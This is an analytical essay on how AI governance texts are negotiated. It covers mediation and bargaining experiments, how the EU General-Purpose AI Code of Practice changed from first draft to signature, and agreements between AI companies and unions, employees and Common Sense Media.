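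A single draft helps because people find it easier to criticise than to concede. If a developer and a campaigner each bring their own text, every change is a concession by one of them. A draft that belongs to neither can change a lot before anyone has to admit to changing their position.

In open meetings, a campaigner whose supporters are watching has a reason to sound tough, as does an executive whose investors are watching. Both will find it embarrassing to back down from what they said, and they may end up addressing their own side instead of each other.

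Privacy can help even when nobody is posturing for an audience. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) analyses competing firms that each have private knowledge of the demand for their product. Under certain conditions, public announcements convey nothing, because every firm prefers to send the same message whatever its demand. A mediator can still get honest reports by giving more informative recommendations to firms that report low demand. Something similar might work for AI incidents. If a convenor asked developers in front of one another whether their controls had ever failed, they would all have reason to say no. A mediator could offer any firm that admitted a failure a fuller, anonymised account of failures elsewhere.

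But honesty doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had pairs of people negotiate over how to share a resource. Each person knew their own strength but not their opponent's, and strength determined what they would get if the talks ended in conflict. Some pairs sent messages about their strength directly to each other before making demands, while others sent them to a mediator and received recommendations. People were significantly more sincere with the mediator, as the theory predicted, but they resolved the dispute peacefully no more often, even when the mediator was a computer that followed the theoretically optimal programme. Mediation didn't increase agreement because its best result required nearly everyone to be completely truthful. Small lies barely reduced the payoffs of the people who told them, but caused significantly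 more conflict.

A mediator may also want an agreement too much. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) describes an experiment in which buyers and sellers argued over a purchase with an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. If the buyer and seller walked away, they and the human mediator all lost a bonus. Professional mediators face a milder version of this incentive, since a failed process doesn't help their reputation. The easiest way for them to avoid failure is to weaken the text until nobody objects to it.

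The Dumfries House talks are the closest the main AI texts have come to mediation. According to LaCasse, Ditchley both facilitated the discussions and drafted the framework. King Charles said there had been "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but nobody outside the talks knows what the disagreement was about. An early draft may have included a commitment that developers could fail to meet, and Ditchley may have removed it to keep them in the talks, or the text may have been vague from the start. The principles are so hard to break that the question of whether parties keep to a mediated text hardly arises.

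### A third player with no power

Bargaining experiments can test some of these ideas on real people, but only by analogy, because the participants are usually students dividing money or points. Several of these experiments are relevant to what happens to someone who is present but has no leverage.

In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum and another, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers usually offer much more than the minimum, because responders often reject offers they find insulting. The economists Werner Güth and Eric van Damme (1998) added a third player, who received whatever share the proposer allotted but had no say. They recruited 216 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and varied what the responder could see before deciding.

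When the responder could see every share, experienced proposers gave the responder about a third of the total and the powerless player less than a tenth. Experienced responders never rejected a proposal purely for the powerless player's sake. Later work has found much the same, and *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game* notes in its literature review that powerless players mostly receive small amounts.

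This suggests that campaigners can't count on the convenor to protect their interests. A government can refuse to issue a text, just as the responder can refuse a proposal, but it is likely to use that power for its own priorities.

In some rounds of the same experiment, the responder could see only the powerless player's share. Proposers then gave that player more and the responder almost nothing. Güth and van Damme interpreted the larger shares as a way of pretending to be generous overall. If developers behave similarly, outsiders can expect to win concessions that legislators and journalists will notice, such as a seat on an advisory panel, but have more reason to worry about clauses that nobody else will read.

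### Negotiators who answer to someone

The powerless player in that game brought nothing to the group, but in the experiment reported in *Accountability and Coalitions* (Bouwman, van Thiel and colleagues, 2017), every player had something to contribute, and any two could leave the third out. Players A and B could share 60 points, A and C 40, B and C 70, and all three together 80. No division of the 80 points is stable. To keep every pair from breaking away, each pair's combined share would have to be at least what the two could get without the third player. Those amounts add up to 170 and count each player twice, so the three would need 85 points and have only 80.

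Students who answered to nobody included everyone in the deal in 48 of 54 rounds (89%). In other groups, each player had a viewer who received a bonus equal to 30% of the player's points, commented partway through the round, and could fine the player two points at the end. These groups included everyone in only 22 of 60 rounds (37%). Four of the 60 rounds ended with no deal, which never happened without viewers.

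Bouwman and colleagues see some support here for the idea that negotiating behind closed doors produces better results for the group. That may be right, but the viewers in this experiment profited only from their own player's points, so they had reason to urge selfishness. Members of a campaign group might instead want the text to be good for people in general, and be happy for others to share the credit. The sample was also small. The 114 rounds came from 87 students on one course, divided into 19 groups, so the rounds are not independent tests.

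Psychologists have also varied what a negotiator's own side asks for. In one experiment, 93 pairs of people, mainly students, negotiated an employment contract as union and management representatives after reading messages from the people they supposedly represented. In a negotiation with room for mutual gain, 13 pairs failed to agree when both sides' messages demanded toughness, compared with 4 when both urged cooperation. A second experiment, with 110 pairs, matched representatives of a tough side against representatives of a cooperative one. When one side's gain was the other's loss, representatives of the tough side averaged 651 points and their opponents 507.

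A campaign group with militant supporters might therefore do well against a developer whose investors want to avoid conflict, but deadlock would be more likely if the investors were equally militant. Even a minority of militants may be enough to have these effects. *When Constituencies Speak in Multiple Tongues* reports two experiments in which participants acted as sellers for a divided group. In the first, the 61 participants mostly followed the majority, but a competitive minority could weaken the majority's influence, while a cooperative minority could not. In the second, which had 132 participants, competitive minorities had influence whether the group would decide by majority or had to be unanimous.

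One way convenors can reduce this pressure without shutting constituents out is to invite teams instead of individuals. O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, found that lone negotiators became competitive when they were accountable to constituents, whereas team members shared the pressure and each felt little responsibility for the outcome. That could make a group's delegates more flexible, but also too ready to give way.

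A tight deadline is less dependable. In the experiment reported in *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, time pressure made people less competitive only when they were negotiating for themselves, with no constituents to answer to. A convenor who sets a date for the signing ceremony to encourage agreement may therefore find that it works on the officials but not on the campaigners, who have constituents to answer to.

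Changing what representatives have to answer for may help more. Bouwman and colleagues suggest that those who hold negotiators to account should look at the process as well as the result. This fits research on 88 professional negotiators, in which those who had to justify both how they negotiated and what they achieved tended to get more value out of the agreement than those judged on the result alone. A union or campaign group could ask its delegates which proposals they made, what they learned about the developers' limits and why they conceded what they did, instead of counting how many of its demands survived.

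## The European code of practice, from first draft to signature

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the fullest test so far of whether wide participation changes a text that developers may refuse to sign. About a thousand people and organisations took part. The drafters published three drafts before the final version of July 2025 and explained some of their changes, and campaigners obtained some of the companies' lobbying papers. Together, these documents show what changed and, in several cases, who had asked for the changes.

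### Article 56 and the cost of refusing

A general-purpose AI model is one that people can use for many tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on companies that offer such models in Europe. Under Article 53, they must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but the article doesn't explain how.

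Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply the detail. It directs the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, to encourage and facilitate them, as Lacourt explains in *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Signing helps a company show that it obeys the Act, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and satisfy the AI Office in some other way. Refusing is therefore less attractive than it was in Seoul, where a company that did not join took on no duties.

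In the earlier bargaining example, a developer with a poor outside option accepted a stricter text. That should have helped the code's drafters, but the Commission was also under pressure. It could write its own common rules if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, yet it had spent months presenting the code as the main way to comply. One civil-society participant said the code would be "a joke" if the developers didn't sign it.

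Article 56 also gives developers and outsiders different roles. The AI Office may invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The article did not oblige the office to involve campaigners. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain suggested that the arrangement could count as a compromise, because the office included civil society but gave developers direct access to the authors.

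### Thirteen authors and a thousand commenters

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the drafts. It chose them partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome, according to their opening statement in Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They led four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and how companies govern systemic risks. Yoshua Bengio of LawZero chaired the group on technical safeguards.

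The procedure resembled the single-draft method that mediators use. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. But participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the second came out on 19 December 2024 with comments due by 15 January.

Developers took part in all this and also had separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justifies these workshops by describing developers as the code's "main addressees". The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft.

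The most detailed criticism of this arrangement is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl, based on interviews with participants and confidential lobbying papers. The groups found that fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of organisations invited to the developers' workshops. About 350 other organisations had access only to the working groups and plenaries, where participants submitted questions through an app and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. Most participants there could not unmute themselves and could respond to speakers only with emojis.

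The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) gives a more favourable description, in which participants could give feedback aloud, question the chairs and answer polls. Both accounts could be right, because a few people got speaking slots. But Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the deadline to apply for a slot sometimes fell before participants had seen the document they would discuss. The Commission also promised to send everyone the minutes of the developers' workshops, but several participants told the investigators that it never did.

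Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. According to Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19, the organisers told attendees that only minor changes were still possible.

Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were outnumbered, with a few dozen of them facing hundreds of other organisations. That could have mattered in the working groups, where votes decided which questions came up, but nobody voted on the text. The 13 chairs decided what went into it, so an hour with them in a small workshop probably gave a developer more influence than having several hundred allies in a webinar. Many of the other participants, including trade associations and businesses that build products on the developers' models, weren't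 opponents of the developers anyway.

The contractors who helped the AI Office run the process were a less visible source of influence. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said these contractors reviewed or summarised the written comments for the chairs. One contractor, the consultancy Wavestone, had won a partnership award from Microsoft, and another, the think tank CEPS, counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. A slanted summary could weaken a campaigner's point before any chair read it. There is no evidence that this happened, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

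Access became more unequal towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in June 2025 that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version (*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Tech Policy Press). Torchio and Goodgeri think the Commission mostly managed the process skilfully, but they heard from experts in the working groups that it became much less transparent around the time of the third draft (*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, European Policy Centre brief, 2025).

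### Three provisions in four versions

Unequal access matters here only if it affected the text. Three provisions are worth following through all four versions because developers and outside groups cared about them but wanted different things.

| Version | Discrimination | Checks on training data from third parties | External evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six listed systemic risks | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" before a contract | Proposed |
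| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five risks that signatories "commit to treating" as systemic | Due diligence, assurances from the supplier and, failing those, sample checks | Required for certain risks only |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a second list, "for potential consideration" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | Required "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" |
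| Final text, July 2025 | Not among the four risks that every signatory must address | No separate check | Required, with two exemptions |

### Discrimination and other fundamental rights

According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the systemic risks in the first draft ranged from cyberattacks and weapons to large-scale discrimination. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) asked the chairs to widen the discrimination risk by deleting the words "large-scale" and "illegal". It argued that "large-scale" might lead companies to neglect harm to small minorities, whom the right against discrimination exists to protect. It also argued that "illegal" was a poor limit because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to this technology.

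In Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs kept both words and added notes excluding lawful expression and intentional misuse. But discrimination stayed on the list of risks that every signatory had to address, while privacy violations and child sexual abuse material were on a weaker list of "additional risks for consideration". Torchio and Goodgeri write that this draft made large-scale discrimination optional too, but its text kept it mandatory.

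Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical words, for discrimination to move to the weaker list. They made the request in papers submitted to EU member states and later seen by Corporate Europe Observatory. The chairs made the change in the third draft, which required a company to examine the risk of discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

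The chairs' stated reason, which CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes, was that other parts of the AI Act and other laws deal with such risks better. This is a reasonable argument, because an employer that uses AI to sort job applications knows who applied and who got an interview, and the developer of the underlying model usually does not. The Act has separate rules for that kind of high-risk use. CDT replied that those rules don't cover risks that come from the model itself. The second draft contained a good example of such a risk, a model that passes the same discriminatory pattern on to many products built on it. No single employer could see or remove that pattern.

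Lobbying by companies may not have been the only cause of the change. The AI Office had already noted in the second draft that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines instead. The office pointed out that "systemic risk" is a term in the Act and has to mean the same for every developer, including those that don't sign the code.

The third draft drew fierce criticism. The *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) pointed out that an international scientific report on AI safety treats biased output as an established harm. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to express their "great concern". Hugging Face, one of the developers listed for the developers' workshops, was also dissatisfied. In its *EU AI Act*, it objected to the list of mandatory risks and wanted companies to concentrate on more immediate concerns instead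 of predicting technology years ahead.

The final text partly reversed the earlier narrowing of the risks companies had to address. The chairs of the second, third and fourth groups signed its safety chapter, published as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It requires every signatory to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to that list, but the chairs abolished the optional list, and companies must now consider a wider range of possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and analyse whether any of them is systemic. Torchio and Goodgeri note that companies must document this analysis and publish summaries of their findings.

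Campaigners won back a duty for companies to look for discrimination, but not the duty to treat it as a systemic risk. If a company looks and decides that the risk isn't systemic, the code requires it to do nothing more about it.

### Copyright checks on training data

Developers collect much of their training data themselves with crawlers, programs that copy web pages. They also get datasets from others, who may have copied the contents illegally. The first draft would have committed signatories to carrying out "a reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for a dataset from someone else. It also encouraged them to ask how the supplier had dealt with authors who had opted out.

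Outside groups disagreed about this measure. Authors and publishers wanted strict checks. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, accepted the measure but wanted an exemption for openly licensed datasets that a developer uses without negotiating a contract. It sided with developers against a neighbouring clause in the draft, which encouraged them to make their customers promise to prevent output resembling protected works. COMMUNIA feared that filters for this purpose would block parody, quotation and other lawful uses. Its *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) describes a meeting at which several developers and civil-society groups opposed the clause.

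The chairs dropped the customers' promise from the second draft. Developers would instead try to stop their models from memorising works, and would forbid infringing uses in their terms. The change fairly clearly followed comments, although the chairs could have been responding to either group.

The drafters instead made the text on datasets much stricter. A developer would have to seek assurances that a private dataset complied with copyright law and check whether they were plausible. If it couldn't get enough assurances, which was likely for public datasets, it would have to assess the dataset itself, using the description and a random sample. The new wording therefore increased the work required for open datasets, which COMMUNIA had asked the drafters to reduce.

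Developers fought the copyright measures harder than anything else in the code. An employee of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Google and Microsoft argued in their papers that the measures would "reverse the burden of proof", because the companies would have to show that they had complied, rather than rightsholders having to show that they hadn't. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

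*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) gave developers most of what they wanted. It replaced a due diligence requirement with one to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a data supplier's crawlers had obeyed robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should not copy from a website. Reading the supplier's website could be enough. This test would not detect a pirated library obtained without crawling.

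Corporate Europe Observatory overstates one of the concessions. It reports that a ban on infringing uses of a model became a promise to make reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output, but the third draft contains both. Developers still had to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, except for models under free and open-source licences. The promise to stop models from memorising works did become weaker, changing from "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts".

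The final text dropped even the request for information. Torchio and Goodgeri observe that the remaining duties apply essentially to data from web crawling, whether the developer crawls or pays someone else to do it. They do not cover other sources, such as posts on a developer's own platform.

Rightsholders did gain stronger protection for opt-outs between the third draft and the final text. Websites can express an opt-out in several machine-readable ways besides robots.txt. The third draft only asked developers to make "best efforts" to comply with these, while the final text requires them to comply with any that meet industry standards or are widely used among rightsholders. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out the change in *EU's General Purpose AI Code*. The change helps authors whose publishers know how to express an opt-out, but not those whose books are already in a dataset that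 a developer got from somebody else.

### External evaluation

Of the three provisions, only the third grew steadily stricter, and the chairs recorded who had asked for what. In the second draft, they explain that some respondents wanted more external assessment than the first draft proposed, while others wanted it to be voluntary. Developers worried that there were too few qualified assessors and that testing before release could become a licensing system, but other participants insisted on mandatory tests.

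The chairs tried to satisfy both. External assessors would examine a risk before release if the company couldn't show that its model added nothing to the risks from models already on sale, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A company that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could do the work internally. Companies could also reject assessors' recommendations, as long as they recorded their disagreement. All sides asked for a clearer account of who would count as qualified, and the chairs supplied criteria for expertise, security and independence.

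The third draft made external assessment the default. A company would need it before every release of a model with systemic risk, "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe", rather than only in certain situations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the draft was considerably diluted overall but welcomed this change because it made it harder for companies to exclude themselves. Some industry bodies called the assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*.

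The requirement remained in the final text. A company can avoid it if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if the company searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator. Torchio and Goodgeri expect the first exemption to matter less than it might appear, because developers like to present each new model as different from the last. But a developer could advertise a model as a major advance and still argue to a regulator that the advance had no bearing on biological weapons.

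The testing clause was a success for the groups that wanted mandatory testing, but it probably burdened developers less than the copyright measures would have. Most large developers already had some outside testing, and several had promised it in earlier commitments. The Ada Lovelace Institute said the third draft largely drew on companies' existing practices and voluntary promises. If so, the clause is less stringent than it looks, and its main effect may be to stop developers from testing less when they are in a hurry.

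### Who signed

The Commission received the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. At the start of August it published its first list of signatories, which had about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach and signed only the safety chapter, so it must satisfy the Act's copyright and transparency rules by other means. Google signed but said it still worried about the effect on AI in Europe.

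The participation process doesn't easily explain these decisions. All three companies were unhappy with the text and faced the same law, but each responded differently. In a confidential paper in early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign without significant changes. The chairs made significant changes, several of them in the direction Meta wanted, but Meta still didn't sign.

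Google may be a better example of a concession that worked. It too had cast doubt on its participation while the second draft was under discussion, and it signed after the drafters had removed the dataset checks and taken discrimination off the mandatory list. But it could have been bluffing. Signing also brought benefits unrelated to the wording, as the AI Office announced a one-year grace period for signatories' new models and a more lenient approach to fines. A developer with a large European business had good reasons to sign almost any tolerable text.

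xAI's choice is the most informative, because the code's chapters let a company accept one part and refuse another. It took the chapter on severe risks, which included external evaluation, and left the chapter on copyright, which the chairs had already softened. This fits the pattern of the lobbying. Developers seem to have minded promises about catastrophes less than promises about where their data came from.

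### How much can be put down to participation?

The drafts show that comments changed the text. In the second draft, the chairs explained many of their revisions, including some too small to have been made for political effect. They had proposed, for example, that companies' reports on a model match what staff used internally to decide on its release. They removed the requirement after respondents warned that legal departments might then demand approval before anyone researched a risk. That objection could well have persuaded them on its merits. But the chairs rarely name the respondents, so we usually can't tell whether developers or outsiders prompted a revision.

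It is much harder to show that outside groups, in particular, made the code stricter. Someone who wanted to defend the claim could argue as follows:

1. (Request) Outside groups asked for a stricter clause.
2. (Movement) The next version was stricter.
3. (No other cause) Nobody else with influence over the text had a reason to want the change.
4. (Influence) So outside groups probably caused it.

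The stricter opt-out rule satisfies the first two premises but probably not the third. The Act already requires developers to have a policy to "identify and comply with" authors' opt-outs, and a promise of best efforts arguably fell short of that, so the chairs had a legal reason to correct it regardless of who complained. Fundamental rights are a similar case, because they appear in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Members of the European Parliament, who had helped write that definition, were also protesting.

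Campaigners and rightsholders still contributed by drawing attention to both problems, which the chairs had overlooked or accepted in March. Both cases suggest that outsiders did best when they could show that a draft fell short of what the law requires. Such an argument needs no endorsement or threat behind it, because a code that contradicts the Act is useless to the Commission and risky for a company that relies on it.

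The clause on external evaluation is the strongest evidence that outside participants influenced the code, because the Act doesn't clearly require such evaluation and many developers didn't want it. But the chairs might have written the same clause without hearing from campaigners. Several of the thirteen had worked on AI safety for years, and Bengio had repeatedly warned of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The record doesn't show what the chairs would have done on their own.

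Where outside groups and large developers wanted opposite things and the law was unclear, developers mostly won, as they did on dataset checks and on moving discrimination off the mandatory list. Developers could threaten not to sign, and that threat probably mattered more than the workshops. If Google had made the same arguments in a written submission, the chairs would still have had to consider what the code was worth without the company. Campaigners could threaten only to leave, as Reporters Without Borders did, and several feared that leaving would weaken the text.

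Pressure from the US government may also have influenced the code. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that regulation could "kill" AI, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs over foreign fines and taxes on US technology companies. That same month Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that the code would not be an extra burden. The third draft, with its concessions on copyright and discrimination, came out on 11 March. The chairs were formally independent of the Commission, but they were presumably aware of the political pressure, and they knew that the Commission would have to approve what they wrote.

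The best-known act of pressure came too late to explain that draft. The US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter against the code in April, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final text was firmer than the third draft on opt-outs and fundamental rights, so the letter evidently didn't stop every change that developers disliked. It may have prevented larger changes, or contributed to the removal of other provisions in the last months. Torchio and Goodgeri list whistleblower protection among the losses. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the AI Office, and the final text has no such separate commitment.

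The chairs stopped publishing detailed explanations of their changes after the second draft, just when the changes became most controversial. If they had kept stating which objections they accepted, from whom and why, and had circulated the minutes of the developers' workshops, it would be far easier to tell whether a change followed from a good argument or a threat. A convenor who wanted to learn more from the next code could do both with little effort.

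## Agreements between AI companies and unions, child-safety groups and charities

Campaigners who worked on the European code had no leverage except the threat to leave. A group that deals directly with one company sometimes has more, because its members can strike or it can propose a ballot measure. Several such groups have negotiated with AI companies since 2023. Some of the results are employment contracts or proposed laws rather than voluntary commitments, but they still show what a company will concede to a group with bargaining power.

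### Microsoft and the American unions

In December 2023 Microsoft announced a partnership with the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of unions in the United States. According to SHRM's *Microsoft and AFL-CIO Partner on Developing AI*, workers would take their concerns directly to the people who develop Microsoft's AI, Microsoft would teach labour leaders about the technology, and the two organisations would jointly propose policies on skills and support for workers. Microsoft's announcement also describes a "neutrality framework" for workers who want to join a union.

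The AFL-CIO could put little pressure on Microsoft because its unions did not organise the engineers who build the company's models. It could offer political goodwill, which Microsoft wanted. GeekWire saw the deal as part of Microsoft's campaign to distinguish itself from rivals on AI and jobs. Microsoft's commitments were correspondingly limited. It agreed to listen to workers but did not commit to acting on what they said.

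Neutrality is worth more because, although it gives workers no say over AI, it makes it easier for them to form a union that could demand one. Many American employers campaign against a union while staff decide whether to join, and an employer that agrees to neutrality promises not to. Microsoft had already made a similar agreement with the Communications Workers of America. It covers staff at Activision and ZeniMax, two games companies that Microsoft bought, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft partners with major US unions*. The union had leverage because Microsoft needed competition regulators to approve the Activision takeover. It had urged regulators to scrutinise the deal, but supported it once Microsoft agreed to stay neutral. ZeniMax staff formed a union, and in December 2023 they won a clause that requires the company to give notice when AI may affect their work and to bargain over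 the effects if asked.

Neither agreement directly protects jobs. Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in 2025, and nothing in its published terms with the AFL-CIO prevented the cuts. There appears to be no public record of Microsoft changing a product because of the workers' feedback.

### What screenwriters won by striking

The Writers Guild of America got much firmer terms in the same year, after its members stopped work for 148 days. The guild was bargaining with film and television studios, which mostly use AI rather than build it, so the case is only an analogy for AI developers. (One member of the studios' alliance, Amazon, did sign the White House commitments that summer.)

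Before the strike, the guild asked for limits on AI in scriptwriting. The studios refused and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. In the final contract, the studios accepted that AI cannot count as a writer and that its output cannot count as source material. The rule on source material protects writers' pay and credit, because a writer who adapts existing material usually gets less of both. A studio may not require a writer to use AI, and it must tell writers when material it gives them came from AI.

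The studios first offered the guild a promise to talk, much like the one the AFL-CIO accepted from Microsoft. The strike helped turn that promise into rules the guild can enforce through arbitration. But the writers were also striking over pay and the size of writing teams, and actors went on strike too from July, so it is hard to say how much of the pressure on the studios went toward winning the AI clauses. The guild also failed to stop studios from training AI on its members' scripts, and only reserved the right to argue that such training is unlawful.

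### Staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

People who build frontier models could put far more pressure on a developer than screenwriters could. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The employees were defending Altman and, in many cases, the value of their shares, and they did not ask for any safety terms.

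In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Google did not need its employees' consent to do so because they were not a party to the promise.

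A union contract would be harder to withdraw. In May 2026 staff at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, asked it to recognise two British unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union, as their representatives. The request covered around 1,000 staff, according to Fortune (2026). The reported 98% vote in favour included only members of the Communication Workers Union, according to Computer Weekly.

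The staff want Google to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, let employees refuse projects on moral grounds, and create an independent ethics body, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). They also want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state conciliation service.

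By 1 December a formal vote was near, and the number of staff involved had grown to 1,200. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) relies on union supporters, who argue that the company can't easily replace its researchers and worries so much about losing them that it has made no layoffs in years. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned, told Steinhorn that models need constant maintenance and that developers could not withstand a strike, though she did not think one was close.

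DeepMind has answered that staff may bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts the company takes. British law partly supports this position. A union recognised through the statutory procedure can insist on bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, but it needs the employer's agreement to bargain over anything else. The law also protects strikes only when they are mainly about employment matters. A right to refuse certain projects is arguably a term of employment, but a strike simply to end a military contract might not be protected. DeepMind's researchers may therefore have a great deal of leverage but few lawful ways to use it collectively on the issue they care about most.

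Staff have so far made the most progress on their freedom to criticise the company. Liguori resigned over DeepMind's military contracts and made public an employment contract that banned criticism of the company for life (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Dozens of colleagues discussed the clause on an internal platform, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026). Google now says it does not apply the ban to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, but Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that researchers still want it to amend existing contracts. Steinhorn heard that the company is looking into this.

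OpenAI similarly backed down in May 2024, after the press revealed that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to disparage the company. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers not to punish criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body. Both companies seem to have responded more to publicity than to any threat to stop work. The change they made was also easy to make, although it could matter for safety if it makes staff readier to speak up.

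Another British union, Prospect, signed agreements giving it access to Meta's and Google's UK offices. The Meta agreement, signed in September 2026, covers about 5,000 staff, and the Google one, signed in November, covers more than 7,000. Google will let Prospect speak to employees in person and online. Prospect hopes to recruit enough of them to win recognition, which would give it a say over pay, flexible working and how the company introduces AI. Google conceded little by granting access. Three days before its announcement, a new law had given unions a right of access, with fines of up to £500,000 for employers that keep refusing, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

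### OpenAI and Common Sense Media

Common Sense Media, an American charity that advises parents on films, apps and games, gained bargaining power with OpenAI through California's ballot initiative process. Campaigners who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law to the state's voters without the governor's approval.

Common Sense Media had first sponsored a bill that would have made companies meet safety requirements before offering companion chatbots to minors. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. The charity's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". The charity then rewrote much of the bill as a ballot measure and added independent safety audits. The measure was a credible threat to OpenAI,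 and in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, the law firm Jenner & Block expected it to qualify for the ballot and noted that it had strong public support.

OpenAI responded in December with a ballot measure that largely repeated an existing law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Each measure stipulated that the one with more votes would win, according to CalMatters (2026). OpenAI's weaker version could therefore have cancelled the charity's even if a majority of voters had approved both, so OpenAI could now expect a better result without a deal, and the charity a worse one.

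The two sides merged their measures on 9 January 2026. The joint text went well beyond OpenAI's first version:

- Developers would have to estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to anyone who appeared to be under 18.
- Independent auditors would look for risks to children and report them to the state's attorney general.
- Companies could not aim advertising at children, or sell their data without a parent's consent.
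- Chatbots could not simulate romantic relationships with children, encourage them to withdraw from family and friends, or claim to be sentient.

The charity gave up proposed bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using any chatbot capable of sexually explicit talk. The second was probably the larger concession, because it would have kept minors off such chatbots, whereas the joint text only required chatbots to behave differently with them. OpenAI's concessions were smaller than they look. It had said in September 2025 that it was already building a system to predict users' ages, so requiring one may have burdened its competitors more. The audits were a more substantial concession.

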